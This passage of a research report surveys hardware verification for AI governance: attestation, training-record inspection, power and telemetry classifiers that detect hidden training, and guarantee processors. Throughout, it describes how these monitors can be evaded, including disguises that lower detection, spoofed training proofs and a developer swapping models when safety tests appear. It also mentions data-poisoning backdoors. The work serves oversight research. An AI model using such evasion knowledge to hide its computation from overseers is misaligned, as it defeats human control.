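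The hash must also cover more than the weights. Baker and colleagues mention a developer whose code switches to a safer model whenever a question looks like a safety test. Each model would have a correct hash, and only someone who examined the surrounding code would discover the switch. A model that passes a test by itself may also behave differently once a company gives it web access and new standing instructions.

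The larger limitation, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge, is that even if a verifier can prove that a model scored below some level on a test of dangerous abilities, a separate analysis has to establish whether the test serves the policy's purpose.

### Leased models with a meter and an off-switch

Mithril Security has also built a prototype for leasing models. The owner's model runs in an enclave, another name for a trusted execution environment, on the customer's machine. The enclave meters how much the customer uses the model and contains an off-switch that the owner controls.

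Giving a model's decryption key only to machines that pass attestation creates a more selective off-switch than the ones Petrie proposed for whole chips. If a hospital's lease on a model ends, the model stops, but the hospital can keep running other programs on the same hardware. The customer can copy the encrypted weights to another machine, but they are useless there unless that machine passes attestation and receives the key. This doesn't protect models whose weights are already public or copies stolen before encryption.

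The commercial incentive for attestation is strong, because model owners want to sell to customers who won't send their data to an outside cloud. NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use its confidential computing to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. In October 2026, NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI lab operate and verify dedicated servers in someone else's data center.

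Like an operation counter, the meter can't distinguish a sales letter from a fraudulent email of equal length. Many customers would also want the enclave to hide their prompts from the owner. If it does, the owner has little information for deciding whether to end a lease for misuse. A classifier inside the enclave could report suspicious requests, but it would make the same errors as the one in the chat service.

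### When the owner of the machine is the suspect

All these proposals depend on the hardware protecting its keys and reporting the right hashes. Its record so far is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with new firmware, and attestation then helps a verifier see who has installed it. Fixing a flaw in the circuits themselves usually requires replacing the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

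A more basic difficulty is that someone with physical access to a server can defeat current attestation, as researchers showed in 2025. Intel considers such attacks out of scope, meaning its technology is not designed to withstand them.

That position is easier to accept in a commercial cloud, where the operator would risk its business by attacking its customers and can restrict who enters the building. Under a treaty, the government that might want to cheat controls the building, the staff and the machines. The chat service poses the same problem on a smaller scale if it owns its servers, because the company has physical access to the hardware meant to prove that it is keeping its promise.

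Ansari argues that complete protection against a state is unrealistic, so hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident, as seals and inspections do under international nuclear safeguards. Baker and colleagues suggest combining secure boot with random inspections, and also mention sealed enclosures and security cameras. A verifier would then accept an attestation report only from a server whose seals were intact at the last inspection, so the report's reliability would depend partly on how often and how thoroughly inspectors checked.

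## Usage logs and the inspection of training records

An attestation report describes the software on a chip at one moment, usually startup, while a usage log covers what the chip does afterward. A chip can record when it was busy, how many operations it performed and how much data it exchanged with other chips, and it can store hashes of its memory contents. It can do all of this without interpreting the computation, and an inspector can examine the records weeks later.

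Even a perfect usage log does not stop or slow the training of a forbidden model. Logs deter a violation only if the chip's owner expects someone to read them and impose a penalty.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

Later work on checking training runs draws on a design from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022.) It works as follows:

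1. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to storage that the owner controls.
2. The firmware hashes the copy and saves the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to.
3. The owner keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of the full set of weights at intervals, called checkpoints.
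4. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner has to supply a transcript of a training run that would have produced those weights.
6. If the transcript is genuine, the inspectors check whether the run followed the rules.

The snapshots have to be taken at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. A large model is spread over many chips, so a snapshot contains only a slice of it. But even a slice has millions or billions of numbers, which all depend on the data and settings of the run. Shavit therefore thinks it plausible, though unproven, that an owner could not find a false training history that produces the same numbers.

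Both sides test the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that they both accept and that has no outside connection, so the owner doesn't have to show the inspectors any weights or data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such checks were one to five years away.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose 1 percent of an owner's chips have worked on a forbidden run. A randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of being innocent, so the probability that 300 inspections find at least one guilty chip is

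1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips used in a violation and hardly at all on the total number of chips, so 300 inspections work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. If only 0.1 percent of the chips were used in a violation, reaching the same confidence takes about 3,000 inspections.

Inspecting a chip used in an illegal run reveals the violation only if the chip saved a snapshot during the run. Shavit assumes each chip saves one every ten days on average, so over 30 days a chip has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one. Accounting for chips without a snapshot lowers the probability of detection in the example only slightly, to 94 percent. Snapshots taken before the run passed the legal limit don't prove a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

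Shavit calculated how many H100s inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days:

| Computation limit | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Large training runs are easier to catch because they need more chips. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could police runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

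These figures assume that inspectors choose at random, that the chips log accurately and that the register is complete. The choice would not be random if an owner could declare certain racks "under repair" on inspection day. The logs may also be inaccurate, since an owner can tamper with the chips. Shavit relies on inspectors noticing the physical damage that most hardware attacks cause, but an attack through a software flaw might cause none.

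The register is probably the weakest point. Shavit would start it at the chip factories and update it at each sale. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips. Smuggled chips and many chips sold before the register existed would be missing from it, so no number of inspections could find them. Some listed chips would also be exempt from logging, because Shavit found no reliable way to distinguish AI training from work such as climate modeling.

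Even a successful inspection may come late. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run 30 days after it ends, the owner has had the finished model for a month and may have copied it anywhere.

### Recomputing parts of a run

Matching hashes show that nobody has altered a stored record since the chip made the hash, but not that the recorded computation was correct. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes this distinction for its own logging system. To check correctness, someone has to redo some of the computation.

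*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a way to check a training transcript without repeating the whole run. The verifier takes two neighboring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, trains on the data listed in the transcript, and compares the result with the later one. If a run has 1,000 such segments, recomputing ten takes about 1 percent of the compute used in the original training.

The two results rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of operations. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh et al., 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. Different GPUs add in different orders, so a verifier has to accept any result within some tolerance.

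That tolerance helps cheats as well as honest owners. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that people could fake such proofs with far less computation than earlier work suggested. It concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how training works. Shavit's setting is harder still, because a government hiding a forbidden run might spend more on a fake than it spent on the run, while a thief passing off a stolen model as original needs a fake that costs less than training.

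Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two defenses. The developer must commit to randomly chosen starting weights and a random data order before training, and so can't arrange them afterward to reach a chosen result. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint "remembers" the data it has supposedly just seen. For an example d and weights W, the score is

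M(d, W) = average error on unseen text − error on d.

In experiments with GPT-2 and other small language models, the average score for each batch of data peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. A developer who faked a checkpoint, or secretly skipped much of the data, would disturb that pattern. The checks can add as little as 1.3 percent to the original run's computation. However, Choi and colleagues describe them as heuristics and expect them to miss changes to a few data points, which can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

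Exact recomputation would remove the tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer logs its rounding choices so that an auditor with a different GPU can copy them, though the logs take a lot of storage. Badash and colleagues instead reproduced bit for bit, on an ordinary processor, the matrix multiplications of three NVIDIA GPU generations, knowing only which GPU had run them.

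In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a whole model reproducibly. Their company, Gensyn, fixed the order of every addition while training a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay a training step on a single consumer GPU or an Apple computer and should get exactly the published result. Training ran about five times slower than with standard software, so the 29-day run in the earlier examples would take nearly five months.

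Even exact replay can detect an altered step only if the auditor replays that step. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, so if only one had been altered, an auditor who replayed 300 at random would have about a 0.4 percent chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to divide up the replay of the whole run.

Cryptography offers an alternative to replay. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how a developer can use zero-knowledge proofs to prove that a training step used particular data and weights without revealing either. These proofs still take a lot of computation to produce.

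### Recording network traffic

Shavit's snapshots depend on the owner's chips to record their own activity. Baker and colleagues argue that this creates a conflict, because the same chip has to do the work and verify it. Better security can make the chip slower or delay its release, and a rival government may distrust the company that made it. A separate recording device can be much simpler, both sides can inspect its design, and some versions can be added to existing data centers.

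A device outside the chip can only infer what happened inside. A tap on a server's network connection might receive 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Recording the faster links between individual chips would require redesigning hardware that is often proprietary. Encrypted traffic is useless to inspectors unless the operator shares the keys. Baker and colleagues also call it an unsolved problem to confirm from the recordings that a cluster ran only the declared program.

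*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that avoids much of the volume of records by recording only at the boundary of the data center. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves, the verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility and repeat the computation. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chips. If the operator has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one misreported record.

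With this device, neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters in the optical fiber give each side a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes go to the verifier. The device has not been built yet, and it works only if the building has no other connection to the outside. It doesn't stop a hidden job from running, but it makes a large result hard to get out.

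### What the training data teach

If all these checks succeed, inspectors know which code and data produced the weights. They can then use the transcript to check rules about total computation, or about the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But to check a rule that the data must not teach weapon design, someone has to read the data.

One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 80,000 years to read a training dataset of 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Random sampling works much less well for training data than for chips, because a large training run has to use many chips, while dangerous material can be a tiny part of a dataset. If 1,000 documents out of 10 billion explain how to make a weapon, a random sample of a million documents has only about a 10 percent chance of including one of them.

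A trained model could screen every document, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, people would have 10 million documents to review. Baker and colleagues also suggest tracing samples to their sources and checking whether the text has normal statistical properties. These methods can help expose disguised data, but they don't settle what to do with a toxicology textbook, which could help someone treat a poisoning or choose a poison.

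### Prompts and replies

Exact records are easier to obtain for inference than for training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that standard software usually gives bit-for-bit identical results if the verifier knows the GPU model, the software versions and a few other settings. Most of these stay fixed while a service runs. The main exception is the number of requests the GPU handles at once, which the operator can log as one extra number per step. Some compressed models still gave varying results.

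An operator can use such a log to prove that a particular model gave a particular reply to a particular prompt. *Beyond Training* (2026) separates monitoring, which is how a regulator learns what happened, from verification, which shows that the monitoring report is true. Neither determines whether the reply helped someone commit a crime, so a person or a trained classifier has to read the conversation to judge that. Someone reading the log has more context than a filter that checks one reply at a time. For example, ten questions that look harmless separately may form a plan when they come from the same account over a month.

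Storing the logs is cheap, since a million two-kilobyte replies a day take up only two gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger problem, because users tell chatbots about illnesses, legal troubles and unreleased products. Baker and colleagues warn that merely storing such data creates a risk of leaks and may conflict with data protection law. Some AI companies offer customers a "zero data retention" option, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep logs. Baker and colleagues suggest letting small customers simply declare that their use is compliant, since a large violation would then require many of them to collude. That would protect most people's conversations, but it would miss an individual who wants help with a single attack.

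Another compromise is to keep the logs but restrict when anyone may open them. A service could encrypt each day's conversations and divide the key among the company, a regulator and a court. It would immediately give the regulator a hash of the encrypted file, so that nobody could change the file later without detection. After a serious incident, the key holders would open only the relevant accounts, much as investigators listen to a cockpit voice recorder after a crash. A fixed delay before inspectors may read the logs is a weaker protection, because it would help a company whose product plans soon go out of date but not a user whose medical history is just as private a year later.

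Incident-only access works only if someone recognizes the incident and connects it to the service while the logs still exist. If the service deletes logs after 90 days and an attacker prepares for six months, about half the conversations will be gone by the time of the attack. The rest may help investigators identify the attacker and help the developer correct the model, but nobody will have read them when they could have served as a warning.

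## Recognizing AI training from electrical and performance signals

An observer without hashed records of a computation may still be able to tell what kind of work a chip is doing from side effects such as memory traffic and power draw. NVIDIA sold a product based on this idea in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for its graphics cards, so it designed the driver for the new GeForce RTX 3060 to detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. Wuebbling (2021) announced the limiter in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*.

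Ethereum mining was fairly easy to recognize. Miners ran the Ethash algorithm, in which each guess reads 64 blocks of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in a table of several gigabytes. That is about 8 kilobytes per guess, so an RTX 3060, which reads 360 gigabytes a second, can make at most 44 million guesses a second. Few games use memory like this. NVIDIA's announcement does not list the attributes that trigger the limiter, but the memory pattern is an obvious candidate.

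The limiter throttled only Ethash and similar mining algorithms, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*. Mining other coins therefore remained profitable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*. Even a slight change to Ethereum's rules would probably have made the limiter useless. NVIDIA also soon released a driver without the limiter by accident, as reported in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*.

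Detecting AI training is harder than detecting Ethash mining, because every miner has to follow Ethash's published specification exactly, while developers can train a model in many ways and rewrite the software whenever they like.

### What happens in a training step

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step has three phases:

1. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and produces outputs.
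2. In the backward pass, the chip computes how much each weight contributed to the errors. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.
3. In the optimizer update, the chip adjusts the weights.

Inference consists only of forward passes, so a detector can look for the backward pass and the optimizer update. The optimizer update is especially distinctive because it moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic. For a model with 8 billion weights, the chip might have to move about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes. This takes an H200, a newer relative of the H100 with faster memory, about 27 milliseconds. During that time the matrix circuits are mostly idle, and the current drops.

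Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, regard energy as the hardest feature to disguise, because training on a given number of tokens takes three times as much computation as running inference on them, and nobody can skip the extra work and still train the model. But a power meter doesn't measure the number of tokens, so total energy alone can't distinguish training on a million tokens from inference on three million, which takes about as much computation. The detectors rely mostly on how power and other readings change over time.

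### Classifiers trained on known workloads

Researchers usually build a detector by training a classifier on recordings of many known workloads. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, such classifiers had identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers. But nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work, and no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Several studies have since addressed both gaps.

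Rahman and Tajdari's study, from June, tested a classifier that detects AI training from nine readings NVIDIA's GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, each sampled once a second. The researchers ran 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. They also ran 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier correctly identified whether a workload was training 98.2 percent of the time, and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the work that was not training. When the researchers left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data, accuracy on that model stayed above 99 percent for undisguised work.

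Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they designed new disguises and retrained the classifier on them. The retrained classifier caught every disguise it was trained on. A more realistic test is to hold one family of disguises out of training at a time, because a real operator may invent a new one. On average, the classifier was 95.2 percent accurate on held-out families designed without access to its inner workings. In the last round, the attacker could study an earlier version of the classifier, and detection of held-out disguises fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

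These results depend on genuine readings. An operator who controls the server's software could invent readings or replay ones recorded during permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for signed reports, secure boot for the monitoring software, and counters that the operator can't alter. Their classifier would then rely on the same kind of protected hardware as attestation.

An external sensor does not rely on the GPU's own reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their September study has 930 five-second recordings. They recorded each of 17 language models ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training, and recorded each of 25 non-AI workloads ten times. The models had 4 to 21 billion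 weights.

The classifier first detects whether a recording shows AI work, then whether that work is training or inference. It uses 30 features of the signal, such as the share of power at each frequency, but not the overall strength of the current. On models not in its training data, it sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, compared with about 55 percent for always guessing "training". Accuracy was still about 95 percent with 1/256 as many readings, so the expensive sampling rate was unnecessary.

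Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected training at least 99 percent of the time for three disguises. For the fourth, detection ranged from 48 to 88 percent, because the optimizer update took only about 1 percent of the recording and barely affected five-second averages.

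To catch these brief updates, the researchers added a rule that looks for the update directly. It computes

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current),

which is close to zero during steady forward and backward passes. If the dip is deep enough, and most of the signal during it is at low frequencies, the rule relabels the recording as training. Detection of the hardest disguise then rose to at least 98 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp devised the rule after seeing how this disguise worked, so the result doesn't show how well they would do against the next one. Still, the disguises were expensive for the operator. In the four models for which they report the cost, training was between 28 and 69 percent slower.

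The recordings are also simpler than real use. Each contains one workload running in a loop on one GPU, and every training recording includes at least one complete optimizer update. The inference recordings cover prefill, in which a model processes the prompt, but not decoding, in which it generates the answer one token at a time.

### Comparing the work with a declaration

In November, Kimpson tested a detector that needs no examples of forbidden work (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). The operator declares what a GPU will do, the verifier records the GPU doing it, and the detector later flags anything that looks different. Training disguised in a new way must closely resemble the declared work to evade this detector, but it can evade a classifier just by looking different from the examples of training the classifier learned from.

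Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 and fitted the detector only to decoding, prefill and idle time. The detector is an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits its data at random points and counts how many splits it takes to isolate a given recording. Unusual recordings take fewer splits and so get higher scores. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using a second recording of declared work, so that 95 percent of its five-second windows scored below the threshold. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed it.

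In the main test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in declared inference. The monitor detected all of them. The median delay was 3.0 seconds across 141 episodes; in the other 47, an alarm was already on when the training began. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. It raised none in the 28 minutes of declared decoding, too short a time to show that alarms would be rare on a busy server.

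The method's accuracy depends on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of later idle time, a failure the verifier would notice at once. A more dangerous failure occurs if the operator secretly trains while the verifier is making the recordings. If about 5 percent of the windows used to set the threshold contain training, the threshold can rise to the level of training scores. The monitor then raises no alarm during permitted work or during some hidden training, so the failure is harder to notice. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and regularly running known training to test the alarm. In one test, though, the monitor still detected ordinary training when it could no longer detect a better-hidden run, so the known training has to include runs that are hard to detect.

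The same study also shows that a classifier can fail outside its original data. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One, which had been trained on disguised workloads, labeled all of the declared prefill as training. The other, which had not, wrongly flagged only 2.4 percent of the prefill but missed every window of one hidden run. Both studies used the same type of GPU and a similar probe, so differences in workloads and recording methods were enough to cause these errors.

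Kimpson's test used a single model with 168 million weights, several hundred times smaller than the 70-billion-weight model in earlier examples. A commercial service may run dozens of models under changing demand, and the verifier would need recordings of every kind of work it does. An alarm also shows only that the work is undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time that the GPU did undeclared non-AI calculations, some of which might have been harmless.

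### False alarms across 100,000 GPUs

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds like a low rate, but a large data center has many GPUs. If the rate held for each of 100,000 GPUs, they would raise

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour,

or about three a second. If it took ten minutes to check each alarm, nearly 1,900 people would have to be on duty at all times. The rate could also be much worse on busy GPUs. Kimpson's 95 percent upper bound for decoding is 6.3 alarms an hour, which would mean 630,000 an hour across the data center.

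Classifiers have a similar problem. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 GPUs are secretly training, and a verifier applies Rahman and Tajdari's classifier once to each. At the rates they measured, it would flag 99 of the 100 along with about 3,060 GPUs that are not training, so only about one flag in 32 would be correct. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the training.

If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs is to average no more than one false alarm a day, each GPU can average no more than one every 2.4 million hours, or 274 years. No laboratory test of one GPU can establish such a low rate, but a test of the whole cluster could. Three days without an alarm would provide 7.2 million GPU-hours, enough to show with about 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low. This assumes that false alarms on different GPUs are independent and that the work during those three days is typical.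 Inspectors would also need to know that nobody was training during the test.

Looking at many GPUs together helps more than perfecting the detector for each one. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, 11,000 false alarms an hour would put about 30 GPUs in alarm at any moment. A hidden training run on 1,000 GPUs would raise that number to more than 1,000. A single GPU that stayed in alarm for a whole day would also stand out. Short, scattered episodes of training would be harder to distinguish from false alarms, and a software update could trigger alarms on thousands of GPUs at once without any violation.

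### One meter for a data center

A verifier could instead put one meter on the power supply of the whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for a regular cycle in the total power draw. When many GPUs train one model, they compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because users' requests arrive at irregular times.

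The cycle's speed drifts as chips heat up or one of them slows down, so a test for a single fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar that follows a changing tone:

1. Divide five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. For each frame, measure how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out from the rest.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the most prominent frequencies, with a penalty for every change of frequency.
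4. Report training if the path's average score exceeds a threshold.

In simulations where training was not disguised, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute periods. An inexpensive meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, a cycle lasting about a second disappears from the data because each reading falls at nearly the same point in the cycle.

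Of eight disguises, only one defeated the method in most five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87 percent of runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per day-long run, or about one false alarm every 1,000 days for a building that ran only permitted work. In small training experiments, the same disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

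This number of alarms is far more manageable, but the evidence for it is weaker. All the power data came from a simulated data center, where the hidden run accounted for 90 percent of the workload's peak power, so the results provide little evidence about detecting a run on 1,000 of 100,000 GPUs. Any other machine with a regular cycle of about a second could set off the alarm. Data center operators already have reasons to smooth out these power swings for the sake of the electricity grid, and equipment that removed them completely would also remove the signal.

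### How much work a power meter can rule out

Kimpson and colleagues also asked how much hidden computation of any kind a power meter could rule out. They describe a GPU's power as

P = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations a second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the power the GPU uses for everything else. A verifier who knew r and P₀ could calculate F from the meter reading. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that r varied by a factor of 25 on an NVIDIA A100, an older accelerator. It ranged from 0.79 trillionths of a joule (picojoules) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on the most demanding numbers. The same energy can therefore pay for very different amounts of computation.

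Their bound, β, is the most hidden work that the meter cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the GPU could do at full speed on its declared work. It is the smaller of two limits:

β = min[ (h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ / F_max) / r_hidden, γ × (1 − h) ].

The first limit is the energy available for hidden work. Here h is the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy use of that work. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the other power use, F_max is the peak number of declared operations per second, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The second limit is the time left over from the declared work, multiplied by γ, the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones.

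Suppose the verifier knows that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers. The measured energy then ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The worst case occurs when the declared work takes 42 percent of the capacity. The uncertainty about its energy is then 0.42 × 1.09 ≈ 0.46 picojoules per operation of total capacity, and uncertainty about other power use adds 0.13, for a total of 0.59. A hidden 8-bit operation uses 0.51 picojoules, so this uncertainty could conceal 0.59 / 0.51 ≈ 1.16 of them. The remaining 58 percent of the time allows the same number, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast (2 × 0.58 = 1.16). The meter could therefore miss more hidden operations than the number of declared operations the GPU could do in the whole period.

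This bound assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value that helps the operator most, which may be impossible in practice. In an experiment, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run. The true worst case on their hardware is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, as most training does, the upper bound falls to 0.66.

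More information about the declared work lowers the bound. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested language-model workloads | 0.071 |
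| The GPU has data loaded throughout, so it never draws as little power as a cold one | 0.059 |

All four rows also require a trustworthy meter and proof that the declared work ran. Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the GPU's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for checking clock speed is ready for use. Without such a check, the bound stays at about 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the energy cost measured on the verifier's hardware is within 0.05 picojoules of the cost on the operator's. The researchers confirmed a gap of about that size only between GPUs of the same model.

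Even if the 0.059 bound applied to a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which the study doesn't establish, the operator could hide as much work as 590 GPUs do at full speed. A power meter is therefore a poor replacement for an operation counter. The training detectors can still succeed because they use the pattern of power over time, while the bound uses only the total. If the hidden work were inference, though, there might be no optimizer update or regular cycle for them to detect.

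### Helpful and harmful requests to the same model

An optimizer update is good evidence of training but doesn't show what the training is for. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient letters and a group that fine-tunes the same model on weapons manuals both run forward passes, backward passes and updates on the same weights. The signal also doesn't prove that the model learned anything, because Kimpson's monitor also flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates.

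None of these studies tested whether helpful and harmful requests to one model leave different physical traces. There may be no difference a verifier could use, as with the two fertilizer questions earlier, but it would be wrong to conclude that meaning never affects the signal.

The closest test is *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which studied an AI agent under one of two secret instructions, either to go ahead with consequential actions or to ask for approval first. A second program on the same GPU measured how long its own small tasks took while the agent was working. The two instructions were equally long, and the agent had processed them before the measurements began. It then received the same task in both cases. From the timing alone, the researchers identified the instruction with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was still about 89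 percent on tasks where both instructions led to the same decision.

The difference arose because the model had a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights. The instruction changed which blocks the model used, and the software ran each selected block separately, so the choice affected the timing. Fu and colleagues had also recorded both instructions with the same task beforehand and only had to decide which recording matched better. A verifier looking for harmful requests would have no such pair of recordings, since people can word a harmful request in endless ways.

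On small devices, electromagnetic emissions can reveal the text a model processes. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), researchers recorded the signals from a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, while it ran a model with 1 billion weights, and used them to extract output tokens and users' prompts. The calculation that scores possible next tokens took 22.5 milliseconds, during which they recorded about 11 million samples. A data center GPU usually processes many users' requests together, which would make it much harder to separate one conversation from the rest.

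Encrypted network traffic can still reveal the topic of a conversation. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers trained to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from more than 11,000 other questions, using only the size and timing of data packets from 28 commercial models. But the topic alone doesn't reveal whether a request is harmful.

*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) monitored the actions of AI agents rather than their text, using radio receivers to check whether a computer was carrying out the steps its agent was supposed to take. In the main test, the system detected all attacks and wrongly flagged 1.16 percent of normal activity. However, the paper states that the monitor "does not infer whether a natural-language plan is morally benign". An agent may perform the same steps whether it emails a confidential file to the right person or the wrong one.

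A study of whether a classifier can detect harmful requests from physical signals would need many matched pairs of prompts and answers on one model, and would have to test topics and wordings that were not in the classifier's training data. If the classifier worked, it would undermine one of the main arguments for physical monitoring, which is that it protects users' privacy. Rahman and Tajdari recommend their nine readings partly because the readings reveal nothing about a user's data. A signal detailed enough to expose a request for a weapon could also expose a patient's question about an illness.

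## Guarantee processors that run updateable rules

Detailed monitoring would threaten privacy less if the analysis took place inside the machine and only the conclusion left it. A guarantee processor is a proposed auxiliary processor that would work this way. It would monitor an AI accelerator, check its work against agreed rules and sign a short statement of the result. It could also block work that breaks a rule.

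The full proposal is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It began with David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version. Dalrymple originally wanted a device that would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself. It would have no software bugs, resist every physical attack and never need to report to an authority.

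A year later, Dalrymple and his co-authors judged key parts of this vision infeasible, at least for early versions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason: "malicious intent is not a technical property observable on-chip". They broadened the proposal to include devices that help owners prove claims about their work but enforce nothing.

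### The processor and its enclosure

A guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, or about 0.5 percent of the total. It also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and a private key for signatures. Its makers could publish the whole design without revealing an accelerator company's secrets, and auditors could then compare randomly chosen chips with it.

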